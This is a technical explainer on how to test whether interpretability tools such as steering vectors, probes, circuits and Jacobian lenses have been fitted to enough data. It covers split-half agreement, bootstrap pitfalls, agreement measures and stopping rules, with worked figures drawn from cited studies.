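Rare, very large contributions can invalidate the law or cause an error that comparing the two halves doesn't detect. If the noise has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, s doesn't exist and the error falls more slowly. For example, if the chance of a contribution larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−1.5), the error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times the data. Activations are bounded in practice, so their variance is finite, but a sample may still be too small to include the largest contributions. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contributes a vector 1,000 units long in a fixed direction, which adds 1 unit to the target. About nine in ten samples of 100 prompts contain no such prompt. The averages of both halves are then missing the same unit, so the distance between them doesn't reflect this error.

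If A and B come from different data sources, their targets differ by some vector D, and the mean squared distance between A and B is the sum of their noise variances plus ‖D‖². More data shrinks the noise but not ‖D‖², so the curve levels off at ‖D‖². Random halves of a single pool share one target, so D is zero, and their agreement doesn't show how a fit to another corpus would compare.

Tools that are not averages may still follow the law approximately. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions fitted to separate examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from N random examples. They proved that the total variance of these directions falls as 1/N for logistic regression, provided that the fit converges and the activations have light tails. They obtained the same rate for differences of means. Experiments with 10 to 300 random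 examples were consistent with this rate for models of images, tables, text, and images with text. But the concept examples stayed fixed throughout, and a typical concept in one widely used image dataset has only about 50. A direction can therefore be very stable across sets of random examples and still depend heavily on which concept examples were used.

A measure computed from a concept direction can stay noisy even when the direction itself is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau also computed the share of inputs in a class for which moving along the concept direction raises the model's score for that class. In most settings, the variance of this share stayed roughly constant as N grew. They attribute this to inputs with almost no sensitivity to the concept, for which tiny changes in the direction flip the sign of the sensitivity. Averaging the share over several independently fitted directions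 reduces its variance.

Smoothing can produce a much larger departure. *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (Krishna, 2026) fitted a simple predictor of hidden tokens to pairs of separate corpora. The predictor counts which tokens occur near each other and falls back on overall token frequencies where it has few counts. Quadrupling each corpus should have cut the mean squared difference between the two predictors' outputs by 75%. It fell by only 5% to 40%, which corresponds to slopes between −0.02 and −0.18 for the distance. With the smaller corpora, the predictors had agreed artificially because both relied on the same default. More data made the counts less noisy but also gave them more influence, and the two effects partly cancelled. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights can behave similarly.

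Small neural networks trained on the same text came much closer to the law, with reductions of 73% to 82%, but differences in the number of passes over the text may explain part of this result. Krishna gave every network the same number of training updates, so networks with more text made fewer passes over it, and longer training increased disagreement in all nine conditions tested.

### Why a bias floor does not show up in the halves

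Let u be what the tool should capture, and suppose that its form can only reach the target t = u + b. The length of b is the bias floor. The full average misses u by b plus noise, with a mean squared error of ‖b‖² + s²/n. The halves are

A = u + b + e_A and B = u + b + e_B

and b disappears from A − B along with u. Krishna derives the general version, which also covers tools that are not averages: the expected squared distance between two independent fits of the same size is twice the variance of one, whether or not the fits are biased.

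The horizontal-only form from the earlier example has the target (4, 0), which leaves a bias floor of 3. Two halves of 1,000 pairs might give (4.2, 0) and (3.8, 0). Half the distance between them is 0.2, and their cosine is 1 because both are horizontal. The better-suited form, which allows any vector, would have slightly lower split-half agreement but come far closer to (4, 3). The ceiling √R doesn't reveal this bias either, because it applies to the cosine with (4, 0).

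With more data, the half-distance keeps falling with a slope of −1/2 while the true error levels off at 3. If the half-distance also levels off, one should look for a difference between the fits that does not average out, such as a different data source or random seed, because the bias floor cannot be the cause. Detecting the floor requires a comparison with something that does not assume the tool's form, such as a direct measurement of the effect the tool is supposed to predict.

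## Running the test: splits, agreement measures, bootstrap and stopping rule

The split-half test takes six steps:

1. Choose the unit to split: a prompt, document, speaker or template, but never a token.
2. Divide the units at random into two equal halves.
3. Fit the tool to each half with identical settings.
4. Measure how well the two fits agree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, 100 times or more if fitting is cheap.
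6. Report the mean agreement r and its spread over the splits, along with the number of units n and the dimension d.

If the estimate is an average, its full-sample reliability R is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the agreement between the two halves. Most mistakes in these steps make the agreement look too high.

### What to split

Data points that share noise have to go into the same half. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four language models to classify the diabetes risk of 768 patients, and varied how the prompt described the cost of a mistake. Each patient appeared in 45 different prompts per model. When they tested probes, they divided the activations into five groups and kept each patient's activations in a single group, so that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data.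 A split-half test on these data should also divide by patient, because dividing by prompt would put the same patient's age and glucose level into both halves.

Shared texts cause the same problem. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) created artificial users who chose between pairs of responses from a common pool. They held out whole prompts. Splitting the data by pair would have put the same responses in both the training and test sets, and a model could have memorised which response wins for a given prompt.

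Sometimes the data could be split by more than one kind of unit. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) treat the choice as depending partly on how the data were sampled. If the clusters were drawn at random from a larger population of clusters, the analysis has to account for the ones that weren't drawn. Suppose 250 contrast pairs come from ten templates. If the steering vector will only be used with those ten, it makes sense to split the pairs within each template. If it should work for other wordings, each half should get five whole templates. Agreement will then probably be lower and vary more between splits, because ten templates are a small sample of possible wordings.

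### Identical settings

Everything the procedure normally estimates from data, such as the mean it subtracts, the scale of each coordinate or the choice of layer, should be estimated separately on each half. If both halves use values computed from the full sample, they share some noise. If the loss is a sum over examples, halving the data doubles the relative strength of any penalty on large weights, so the penalty should be set relative to the average loss.

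Training must also run long enough. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a direction that predicts which of two responses people prefer, using the choices of 941 users. After 1,500 training steps, ten random seeds gave directions with a mean cosine of only 0.82, although the data were the same. After 10,000 steps the cosine was 0.9999. A split-half test at 1,500 steps would have mistaken unfinished training for sampling error. (If seeds still matter once training has finished, one has to cross several seeds with the data halves.)

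Different seeds gave nearly identical directions, but this did not show that there was enough data for the direction to converge. Directions from five different train/test splits had a mean cosine of 0.865, but their training sets overlapped and drew on the same users. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one direction to a group of 470 users and another to a group of 471, the cosine fell to 0.372.

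### What the spread over splits means

A single random split can give an unrepresentative result, so it helps to average over many, but these splits reuse the same data and are not independent experiments. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested whether compressing a model changes its refusal direction, which is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Varshney computed each direction from 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Within the compressed model, 200 random splits of the prompts gave a mean split-half cosine of 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005.

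Varshney concluded that the direction had really moved, because 0.965 is more than two standard deviations below 0.980. The standard error of the mean over splits, 0.0004, would be the wrong measure for this comparison because it shrinks with every additional split, even though no new prompts are added. The comparison was also stricter than necessary, because the 0.965 came from fits to all 89 prompts and the 0.980 from fits to half of them. The Spearman–Brown estimate of agreement between full-sized fits is 0.990.

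For a difference of two means, one can predict r without splitting anything. Let n be the number of prompts in each class, and ρ the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class along one coordinate. The noise ratio q is then 2d/ρ², and the usual formula becomes

r = 1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²))

At six layers of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts in each class, the measured values ranged from 0.979 to 0.994 and were within 0.0008 of the prediction. A large gap between measured and predicted values would suggest that the examples are not independent. Varshney recommends reporting at least n and d next to every such cosine. An earlier study reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision and a compressed model. Without n, readers can't tell whether that is higher or lower than sampling error alone would produce.

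### Agreement measures and chance levels

The right measure depends on what kind of object the fit is. In the table, A and B are the two fits.

| Measure | Suits | Perfect agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | directions, flattened matrices | 1 | 0, with a spread of about 1/√d |
| Relative distance, ‖A − B‖ / ‖A + B‖ | vectors and matrices whose size matters | 0 | about 1 |
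| Subspace overlap | groups of k directions | 1 | k/d |
| Jaccard index | selected sets | 1 | p/(2 − p), if each set is a share p of all items |
| Kuncheva's index | selected sets of equal size | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation of outputs | scores, steering effects | 1 | 0 |
| Share of matching labels | classifiers | 1 | depends on how common each label is |

*Cosine.* *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the 1/√d rule to calibrate cosines between steering vectors, which gives a chance spread of 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. The rule assumes that noise is equally likely to point in any direction. Activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, so it's safer to measure the chance level by shuffling the labels and refitting. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each recorded choice with probability one half, and the refitted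 directions had cosines of 0.004 and −0.011 with the real ones in two datasets. Repeating the shuffle many times would give the chance spread for each dataset. A cosine well above chance can still mean weak agreement, since two directions with a cosine of 0.372 are 68 degrees apart.

*Relative distance.* If B is twice A, their cosine is 1 but their relative distance is 1/3. For two half-averages, the squared relative distance is approximately 1 − R.

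*Subspace overlap.* Sometimes only the space spanned by a group of directions matters, and the individual directions are arbitrary. The overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces is the trace of P_A P_B divided by k, where P_A and P_B are the matrices that project onto them. It equals the mean squared cosine of the *principal angles* θ₁ … θ_k, found by pairing the closest directions of the two subspaces, then the next closest, and so on. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the equivalent distance ‖P_A − P_B‖ = √(2 Σ sin²θᵢ). Two random subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by about 0.002 if they have 10 dimensions and about 0.24 if they have 1,000.

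The *Jaccard index* measures agreement between two selected sets as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared which half of a benchmark's questions different statistical models select as most informative. On a mathematics benchmark, the median index between the two simplest models was 0.40, while two random halves would have an index of about 0.33. Zhang and colleagues compared the tenth of questions on which meaningless text most hurt each language model's performance. The average index between models was 0.09, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

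Kuncheva's index puts such figures on a common scale. As *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives it, two sets of k items that share c items out of a total of N have an index of

(cN − k²) / (k(N − k))

On this scale, 0.40 becomes about 0.14 and 0.09 becomes about 0.07. Both are far below 0.5, the level above which Kuncheva proposed calling a selection highly stable.

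Outputs can agree closely even when parameters do not. The two directions with a cosine of 0.372 gave scores that correlated at 0.924 on held-out pairs of responses. The first group's direction predicted the second group's choices with an accuracy of 0.670, almost the same as the 0.672 achieved with the second group's own direction. Either direction is good enough for predicting preferences, but neither is reliable for describing what it represents, for instance by its cosine with named concepts. When outputs are labels, chance agreement can be very high. Two unrelated classifiers that each answer "safe" 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of texts by chance.

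### Split halves of a circuit

A *circuit* is the set of connections inside a model that contribute most to some behaviour. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits that five open models use to rate a text from 1 to 5. For each task, they built pairs of prompts that deserve different ratings, estimated how much each connection contributes to the difference, and combined the estimates over all pairs. The highest-ranking connections form the circuit.

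To test stability, they randomly split the pairs into halves, ranked the connections separately in each half, and computed the Jaccard index of the two top-100 circuits. They repeated this for ten random partitions. Within each task, every model had the same number of pairs, between 145 and 189 depending on the task, so that sample size would not distort the comparison. The table gives the mean and standard deviation in percent. Random sets of connections overlapped by less than 7%.

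| Model | Grammar (CoLA) | Entailment (MNLI) | Similarity (STS-B) | Preference (RewardBench) | Reviews (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 ± 3.7 | 61.7 ± 5.1 | 75.2 ± 5.0 | 43.5 ± 4.7 | 59.2 ± 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4 ± 3.8 | – | 77.1 ± 4.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0 ± 5.3 | 67.7 ± 3.6 | 73.8 ± 7.4 | 43.3 ± 4.7 | 77.5 ± 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9 ± 8.9 | 64.8 ± 3.3 | 77.2 ± 5.6 | 25.6 ± 5.1 | 22.4 ± 5.7 |
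| Gemma-3-27B | 33.6 ± 6.3 | 30.7 ± 3.4 | 58.9 ± 5.1 | 28.7 ± 4.6 | 34.3 ± 3.5 |

Two lists of 100 connections share 37 if their index is 22.4% and 87 if it is 77.5%. The lowest value, 22.4%, is partly due to the small sample. The index for Gemma-3-12B on Yelp reviews rose from 22.4% with 145 pairs to 46.5% with 500.

Feldhus and colleagues suspect that the low values for Gemma-3-27B come from the larger model having several equivalent pathways, not from instability. Each half of the data may happen to rank different pathways near the top. In support, they report 65.4% overlap on the grammar task when they counted the components that the connections join instead of the connections themselves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model has far fewer components than connections, so a larger share of them will overlap by chance.

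Feldhus and colleagues also warn that split-half overlap measures the stability of the ranking, not the quality of the circuit. On their preference task, the overlap was similar for the two Gemma models, at 25.6% and 28.7%. But when they fed each model the wrong prompt and restored only the top-ranked connections to their correct values, the smaller model recovered almost none of the correct rating, whereas restoring five connections was enough for the larger one.

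Split-half overlap can also be a baseline for judging how much other changes affect a circuit. Feldhus and colleagues found that rewording the instructions changed circuits about as much as switching to the other half of the data. But the original and reworded circuits were both computed from the full set of text pairs. If wording made no difference, they should have overlapped more than circuits from two halves do, so the comparison may understate the effect of wording.

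### The bootstrap

Split-half agreement gives one number for a whole tool. A researcher may instead want to know how far to trust one output, such as a probe's score for a particular text or a token's rank in a lens. The *bootstrap* provides an interval for any such output:

1. From the n prompts, draw n at random with replacement. Some will come up several times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
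2. Fit the tool to the drawn prompts with the usual settings. This fit is called a *replicate*.
3. Record the output of interest.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded values.

The method assumes that replicates vary around the original fit roughly as the original fit would vary around its target. It also assumes independent draws, so each prompt must be drawn with all its tokens, and each template with all its prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters for this reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that ignoring clusters probably made some published confidence intervals for reading-comprehension tests too narrow. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 100 tokens each, drawing tokens separately would make the interval about 3.3 times too narrow.

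**Comparing replicates with the original.** It is tempting to use the cosine between each replicate and the original fit as a measure of convergence. For an average, this cosine is misleadingly high. Suppose there is no signal at all. The original fit W is then pure noise, with a mean squared length of s²/n. A replicate is W plus fresh resampling noise of the same size, so its mean squared length is 2s²/n. The product of W and the replicate averages s²/n, because the fresh noise is unrelated to W. The cosine is therefore

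(s²/n) / √((s²/n)(2s²/n)) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

With a signal, the cosine c between a replicate and the original is √((1 + q/n)/(1 + 2q/n)), exactly as in a nested comparison at half the data. It converts to split-half agreement by

r = 2c² − 1

A cosine of 0.80 between a bootstrap replicate and the full-sample estimate corresponds to a split-half agreement of only 0.28. For an average, the cosine between two replicates also overstates split-half agreement. It equals (1 + r)/2, where r is the split-half agreement, so it is 0.5 even when there is no signal.

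Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, bootstrapped circuits in three small models. They compared circuits from 100 resampled datasets in pairs and found a mean Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits from newly generated datasets agreed better, at 0.79. The bootstrap is supposed to imitate the sampling variation between new datasets, so it may have exaggerated the instability here. They recommend routinely reporting the mean Jaccard index across bootstrap replicates and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. That threshold cannot be applied to split halves.

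**Splitting a resampled dataset.** An interval for r itself can be computed by resampling the prompts and splitting each resampled dataset in half, keeping all copies of a prompt in the same half. If copies can land in both halves, the expected agreement for an average with no signal rises from 0 to about 1/3.

**Noise biases some measures in one direction.** Zhang and colleagues also averaged the absolute changes in accuracy that meaningless text caused. Random variation makes this average positive even if the text has no effect, and an ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't remove the bias. To estimate the bias, they used a different bootstrap, which drew both the "with text" and the "without text" answers from the answers given without the text. They computed the same average many times this way and subtracted the mean of the results from the observed value.

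### When dimensions are not few relative to examples

The bootstrap can fail for regression, and therefore for probes, even when every example is independent. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, simulated linear regressions with p coefficients and n examples, where p was smaller than n but not negligible relative to it. They used the bootstrap only to build a 95% interval for a single coefficient, which should miss the true value 5% of the time.

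One common version of the bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed and reshuffles the prediction errors among them. Its intervals missed the true value 10% to 15% of the time when p was 0.3n, and about 20% of the time when p was 0.5n. A regression with many coefficients fits part of the noise, so the remaining errors are too small. The version described above, which resamples whole examples, makes the intervals too wide. When p was 0.5n, its least-squares intervals were 80% wider than necessary for the simplest data and up to 3.5 times the correct width for other data. This happens because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. If p exceeds 0.63n, the resampled dataset almost certainly contains too few distinct examples for ordinary regression to have a unique solution.

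Probes usually have a penalty on large weights, which can make the solution unique but does not make the bootstrap reliable. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, derived how resampling behaves for penalised linear and logistic regression. They found that bootstrap error estimates were reliable only when examples greatly outnumbered dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimates were inconsistent even with the best choice of penalty. The moral-content probes in OLMo-2 1B have far fewer examples than dimensions, with 64 sentences and 2,048 dimensions. Converting the lowest bootstrap cosines reported for them, 0.74 to 0.80, would give a split-half agreement of only 0.10 to 0.28, but the conversion holds for averages and could be far off for these probes. Fitting probes to separate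 halves would measure the agreement directly.

Disjoint halves have a related weakness. In least-squares regression, the variance of a coefficient is roughly proportional to 1/(n − p). If p is 0.3n, a fit to half the data has 3.5 times the variance of the full fit. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes it has only twice the variance, so it underestimates the full fit's reliability. But r is a fair measure of how well two half-sized fits agree, because the two halves are independent samples. Underestimating reliability is usually the safer error when deciding whether to collect more data.

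### A stopping rule

For an average, a small pilot sample is enough to plan the full one:

1. Choose c, the cosine that the final fit should have with its target.
2. Measure r on a pilot sample of n₀ examples and compute q = n₀(1 − r)/(2r).
3. Collect n = qc²/(1 − c²) examples in total.
4. Split the full sample and check that the halves agree at about c²/(2 − c²).

Suppose a pilot of 200 independent contrast pairs gives r = 0.80, so that q is 25, as in the earlier example. Under the rule, reaching a cosine of 0.98 with the target (c² = 0.9604) takes 25 × 0.9604/0.0396, or 607 pairs. The halves of the full sample should then agree at 0.9604/1.0396, or about 0.92. If they agree at only 0.85, the estimate of q has risen to 54, more than double the pilot's. Either the pilot's agreement was high by chance or the noise isn't averaging out as expected, for example because the new pairs came from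 a few templates.

Uncertainty in the pilot's estimate of r has a large effect on the number of pairs required. The rule would have given 809 pairs if r had been 0.75, but only 428 if it had been 0.85. It is therefore better to average the pilot estimate over many splits and plan for the low end of the plausible range of r.

The tolerance should depend on what the tool is for. The table uses q = 25.

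| Cosine with target (c) | Part of the vector that is off target | Required split-half agreement | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44% of its length | 0.68 | 107 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.82 | 232 |
| 0.98 | 20% | 0.92 | 607 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 0.96 | 1,232 |
| 0.995 | 10% | 0.98 | 2,482 |

In steering, the off-target part is also added to the model's activations and may have side effects. A probe that only has to rank texts can have a much lower cosine, and the tolerance should apply to its outputs instead. Comparisons between directions need the strictest tolerance. If two directions come from separate samples and each has a cosine of 0.98 with the same target, their expected cosine with each other is only 0.96. Interpreting a cosine of 0.95 as a real difference therefore requires more data than it takes to reach 0.98 with the target.

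Adding data in batches and stopping when r first passes the threshold makes a false pass more likely. Suppose the true agreement is too low, but any one check has a 10% chance of passing by luck. Ten independent checks would then produce at least one pass 65% of the time. Checks on a growing sample share data, so the real figure is between 10% and 65%. The value of r at the first pass will also be too high on average, because checks that overestimate r are more likely to pass. Re-splitting the same data until one split passes has the same effect.

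Fixing a few sample sizes in advance, such as 200, 400 and 800, limits the number of checks. The surest remedy is to confirm the result on new data. Zhang and colleagues dealt with a similar bias when they measured how much irrelevant text reduced accuracy on the worst-affected questions. In a supplementary analysis, they used one set of answers to find those questions and another to measure the drop in accuracy. For a fitted tool, the equivalent is to stop, draw a fresh sample of the same size, fit the tool again and compare the two fits. This doubles the data needed, but it measures R directly, without the Spearman–Brown formula.

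## Lenses

A Jacobian lens is an average over prompts, just as a steering vector is an average over contrast pairs. It therefore has no seed variance, and the square-root law and the half-distance result apply to it directly. But it has far more entries than a steering vector and takes much longer to fit, so researchers have a reason to use as few prompts as they can.

### Fitting the Jacobian lens

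A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output number i changes when input number j changes slightly. For the lens, the inputs are the d numbers of the residual stream at one layer and position, and the outputs are the d numbers at the end of the model, at the same position and all later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the procedure:

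1. Run a prompt through the model and store the activations at every layer.
2. Pick one of the d output dimensions and run a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how sensitive that output is to each earlier activation. One pass starts from all positions at once and reaches every layer.
3. Average the sensitivities over token positions. This gives one row of the prompt's matrix at each layer.
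4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other output dimensions to complete the matrices.
5. Do the same for every prompt, and average the matrices entry by entry.

The default is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data. At d = 4,096, that takes about 4.1 million backward passes, which can run in batches. Each sequence contributes one matrix per layer, so n is 1,000, not 128,000.

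### Ten prompts against a thousand

Gurnee and colleagues built Jacobian lenses for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using between 1 and 1,000 prompts, and scored each lens in two ways. First, they used prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as *Mars* on the way to the answer *red*, and checked how highly the lens ranked that concept. Second, they removed the concept's lens direction from the activations and measured how much the model's output changed. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with only ten prompts, and more prompts improved it modestly.

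Ten prompts were therefore enough for a useful lens, but the matrix may not have converged. By the square-root law, its sampling error should fall tenfold between 10 and 1,000 prompts, so the matrix can change a great deal while the scores barely move. The ranking score also counts a concept as found if it appears near the top at any layer, so a badly estimated layer does not lower the score if another layer shows the concept. Claims about what a particular layer contains therefore need evidence about that layer.

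### Heavy tails

Gurnee and colleagues note that the Jacobians of single prompts or positions are sometimes so heavy-tailed that the averaging method matters. Within a prompt, they tried leaving out the first few positions and any position with an unusually long activation vector. Across prompts, they tried taking the median of each entry instead of the mean, and leaving out prompts with unusually large matrices. They scored five recipes with both the mean and the median, and the results were fairly consistent. The mean did slightly better at finding intermediate concepts when the backward pass started one layer before the end.

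Such remedies reduce noise but can also change the quantity being estimated. If an entry is 0 for 90% of prompts and 10 for the rest, its mean is 1 and its median is 0, however many prompts there are. A mean lens and a median lens can therefore converge to different values. The Spearman–Brown formula is only approximate for a median lens, because the median of a full sample is generally not the average of the medians of its halves.

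*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that much of the Jacobians' size within a prompt also comes from relatively few pairs of positions, and proposes building the lens from only the largest ones. An average dominated by a few terms is nearly as noisy as if it contained only those terms, so a long prompt may add less information than its length suggests.

### Early layers need more prompts

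In GPT-2 medium, an old open model with 24 layers and d = 1,024, the error of the Jacobian lens follows the square-root law. The measurement used 128-token passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fit skipped the first 16 positions of each passage, which tend to draw abnormally high attention from the model.

At about 100 prompts, the lens's error fell below the cross-half noise floor, which is the difference between lenses fitted to two non-overlapping sets of prompts. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it may seem. The error of an average is typically half the difference between the averages of its two halves, whatever the sample size, so even a lens fitted to ten prompts would have an error smaller than the difference between its own halves. The important questions are how large the error is relative to the matrix and whether the intended use can tolerate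 it.

The more useful finding is that layers converge at different rates. If the relative error at layer ℓ is c_ℓ/√n, then c_ℓ was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. For the errors to be equal,

c₄/√n₄ = c₂₀/√n₂₀, so n₄/n₂₀ = (c₄/c₂₀)² = 4² = 16.

If 100 prompts are enough for layer 20, layer 4 needs about 1,600. Each prompt also takes longer for layer 4 because the backward pass has to go through more layers. On a single L4 graphics processor, one batch of eight output dimensions took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 for every layer crossed, and each prompt needed 128 batches. That comes to 5.2 seconds per prompt for layer 20 and 23.7 for layer 4. At those rates, the 100 prompts would take about nine minutes and the 1,600 about ten and a half hours. The backward passes for an early layer also cover the later ones, so the total computing time depends on the earliest layer of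 interest.

Part of the difference between layers may arise because relative error is measured against the size of the Jacobian. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change at layer 20 reaches the end largely intact, and the Jacobian there is close to the identity matrix. The identity component is the same for all prompts, so it enlarges the matrix without adding noise, which lowers the relative error. A change at layer 4 passes through twenty layers that respond differently in each context. A linear map may also be too crude a description of those twenty layers, but the resulting error is a bias floor and can't create a difference between the two halves.

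The factor of four comes from one small model and one corpus. A study of another model should measure agreement at each layer rather than assume the same factor or report a single figure for the whole lens.

### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

A Jacobian lens averages over contexts, so even with unlimited data it shows nothing when adding a vector to the activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* works out when such effects cancel. It splits each context's Jacobian into a part common to all contexts and a remainder specific to that context. Averaging preserves the common part. For a given input direction, the squared length of the averaged remainder is the mean dot product between the remainders' responses in two independent contexts. If those responses point in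 unrelated directions, the dot products average about zero and the remainders cancel.

Averaging over later token positions has a similar effect. It preserves a response that stays the same from token to token, but cancels out one that reverses at every token. The lens therefore favours slowly changing content, such as the topic of a document, over quickly changing content, such as the type of each word.

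The theory combines these effects in one formula. For an input direction v of unit length,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

Here a is the average size of the response in individual contexts and positions. The *lag coherence* ρ_τ is the share of a that remains after averaging over later positions, and the *context coherence* ρ_c is the share of that remaining response that is left after also averaging over contexts. A strong but inconsistent direction with a = 10, ρ_τ = 0.5 and ρ_c = 0.1 has a weight of 0.5. A direction with a = 1 and both coherences at 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, so it ranks higher in the lens.

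The researchers tested this theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences with three hidden variables. When they made the variables differ in strength or in one kind of coherence, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in nearly every training run. The size of the coherences in real language models is still unknown.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's lens vector is exactly the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average over contexts, for small changes. The proof needs only the fact that averaging is linear, so the average of the single-context directions is the direction for the average effect. The vector may still be a poor guide to any one context.

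None of this cancellation is sampling error. It belongs to the target, so both halves of a data set will lack the same context-specific content and will agree about its absence. But context coherence also limits how fast the lens can converge. For one direction v, the noise ratio q is the variance of the contexts' responses divided by the squared length of their average:

q = (mean squared length − ‖Jv‖²) / ‖Jv‖²

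The mean squared length is at least the square of the mean length, and by the definition of ρ_c the mean length is ‖Jv‖/ρ_c. Therefore

q ≥ 1/ρ_c² − 1.

The minimum is 0.23 at ρ_c = 0.9, 3 at 0.5, and 99 at 0.1. If each prompt counts as one independent context, the response to a direction with ρ_c = 0.1 will have a relative error of at least 99% after 100 prompts and at least 31% after 1,000. A lens can therefore be accurate along its most consistent directions and mostly noise along others. The cosine between two whole matrices won't show this, because the strongest directions dominate that cosine.

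### A lens that squares before it averages

Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, built a related lens to measure how different two pictures look. They used DINOv2-S, a network that divides an image into patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. They averaged JᵀJ instead of the Jacobian J. JᵀJ records how strongly the output responds to each direction, but not which way the output moves. They kept the 64 directions with the strongest response. They ran passes for random mixtures of the output dimensions instead of one pass per dimension, so the fit took 35 seconds on 100 images.

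To test the fit, they divided the 100 images into disjoint halves, fitted a lens to each half with two random seeds, and measured the subspace overlap with the lens from all 100 images. The four values lay between 0.935 and 0.963. Ten images gave 0.877, and random subspaces would overlap by 64/384, or 0.17. When they instead measured sensitivity at the next block of the network and not at its final output, the overlap fell to 0.510. More images could not close that gap, because the two procedures have different targets. (All these tests used a preliminary definition of the output.)

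The half-sample figures compare each half with the full set that contains it, so they overstate how well the halves agree with each other. For small errors, 1 minus the overlap is roughly proportional to the squared distance between two fits. If the noise in each half were wholly contained in the full fit, the squared distance between the halves would be four times that from a half to the full fit, and the overlap between halves would be about 0.74 to 0.85. But the seeds also changed the random crops and output mixtures, so the fits share less noise than this assumes. If the noise were completely independent, the multiplier would be 4/3 and the overlap 0.91 to 0.95. Comparing the two halves directly would show where the overlap falls in this range.

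A moderate overlap may be harmless here, because directions near the cutoff at 64 can easily swap with those just below it. Two refits with fresh crops and output mixtures had an overlap of 0.962, yet each lost at most 0.35% of the sensitivity that the other captured.

The stability of this lens is weak evidence that the Jacobian lens for language is stable, because this lens averages squared sensitivities and the Jacobian lens averages signed ones. Saini and colleagues chose squares to keep opposite responses from cancelling. If a sensitivity is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the rest, its true average is zero, and any nonzero average from a finite sample is noise. Its square is always 1, so a single context is enough to estimate the average square. A hundred images may therefore suffice for their lens even if a hundred prompts are too few for the Jacobian lens.

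### Prompt counts in later work

Researchers have since fitted Jacobian lenses to very different numbers of prompts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used 24 texts of step-by-step reasoning. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used 100 Wikipedia passages, about as many as the method's public code suggests. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a lens fitted to 616 sequences, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) kept the original 1,000. None of the prompts was longer than 128 tokens.

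For each of these counts, the third column of the table gives the sampling error relative to a 1,000-prompt fit of the same lens. The last column gives the largest noise ratio q at which the lens would still have a cosine of 0.95 with its target.

| Source | Prompts | Relative sampling error | Largest q for a cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutradhar and Roger | 24 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Braun and colleagues | 100 | 3.2 | 11 |
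| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | 616 | 1.3 | 67 |
| *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* | 1,000 | 1.0 | 108 |

A prompt count alone cannot show that a lens is good enough, because q depends on the model, layer and corpus. The required split-half agreement is the same across models, layers and corpora. For a lens to have a cosine of 0.95 with its target, the two halves must agree at about 0.82, whether each contains 12 prompts or 500. But the matrix may not be the right thing to compare, because each study uses its lens for something different.

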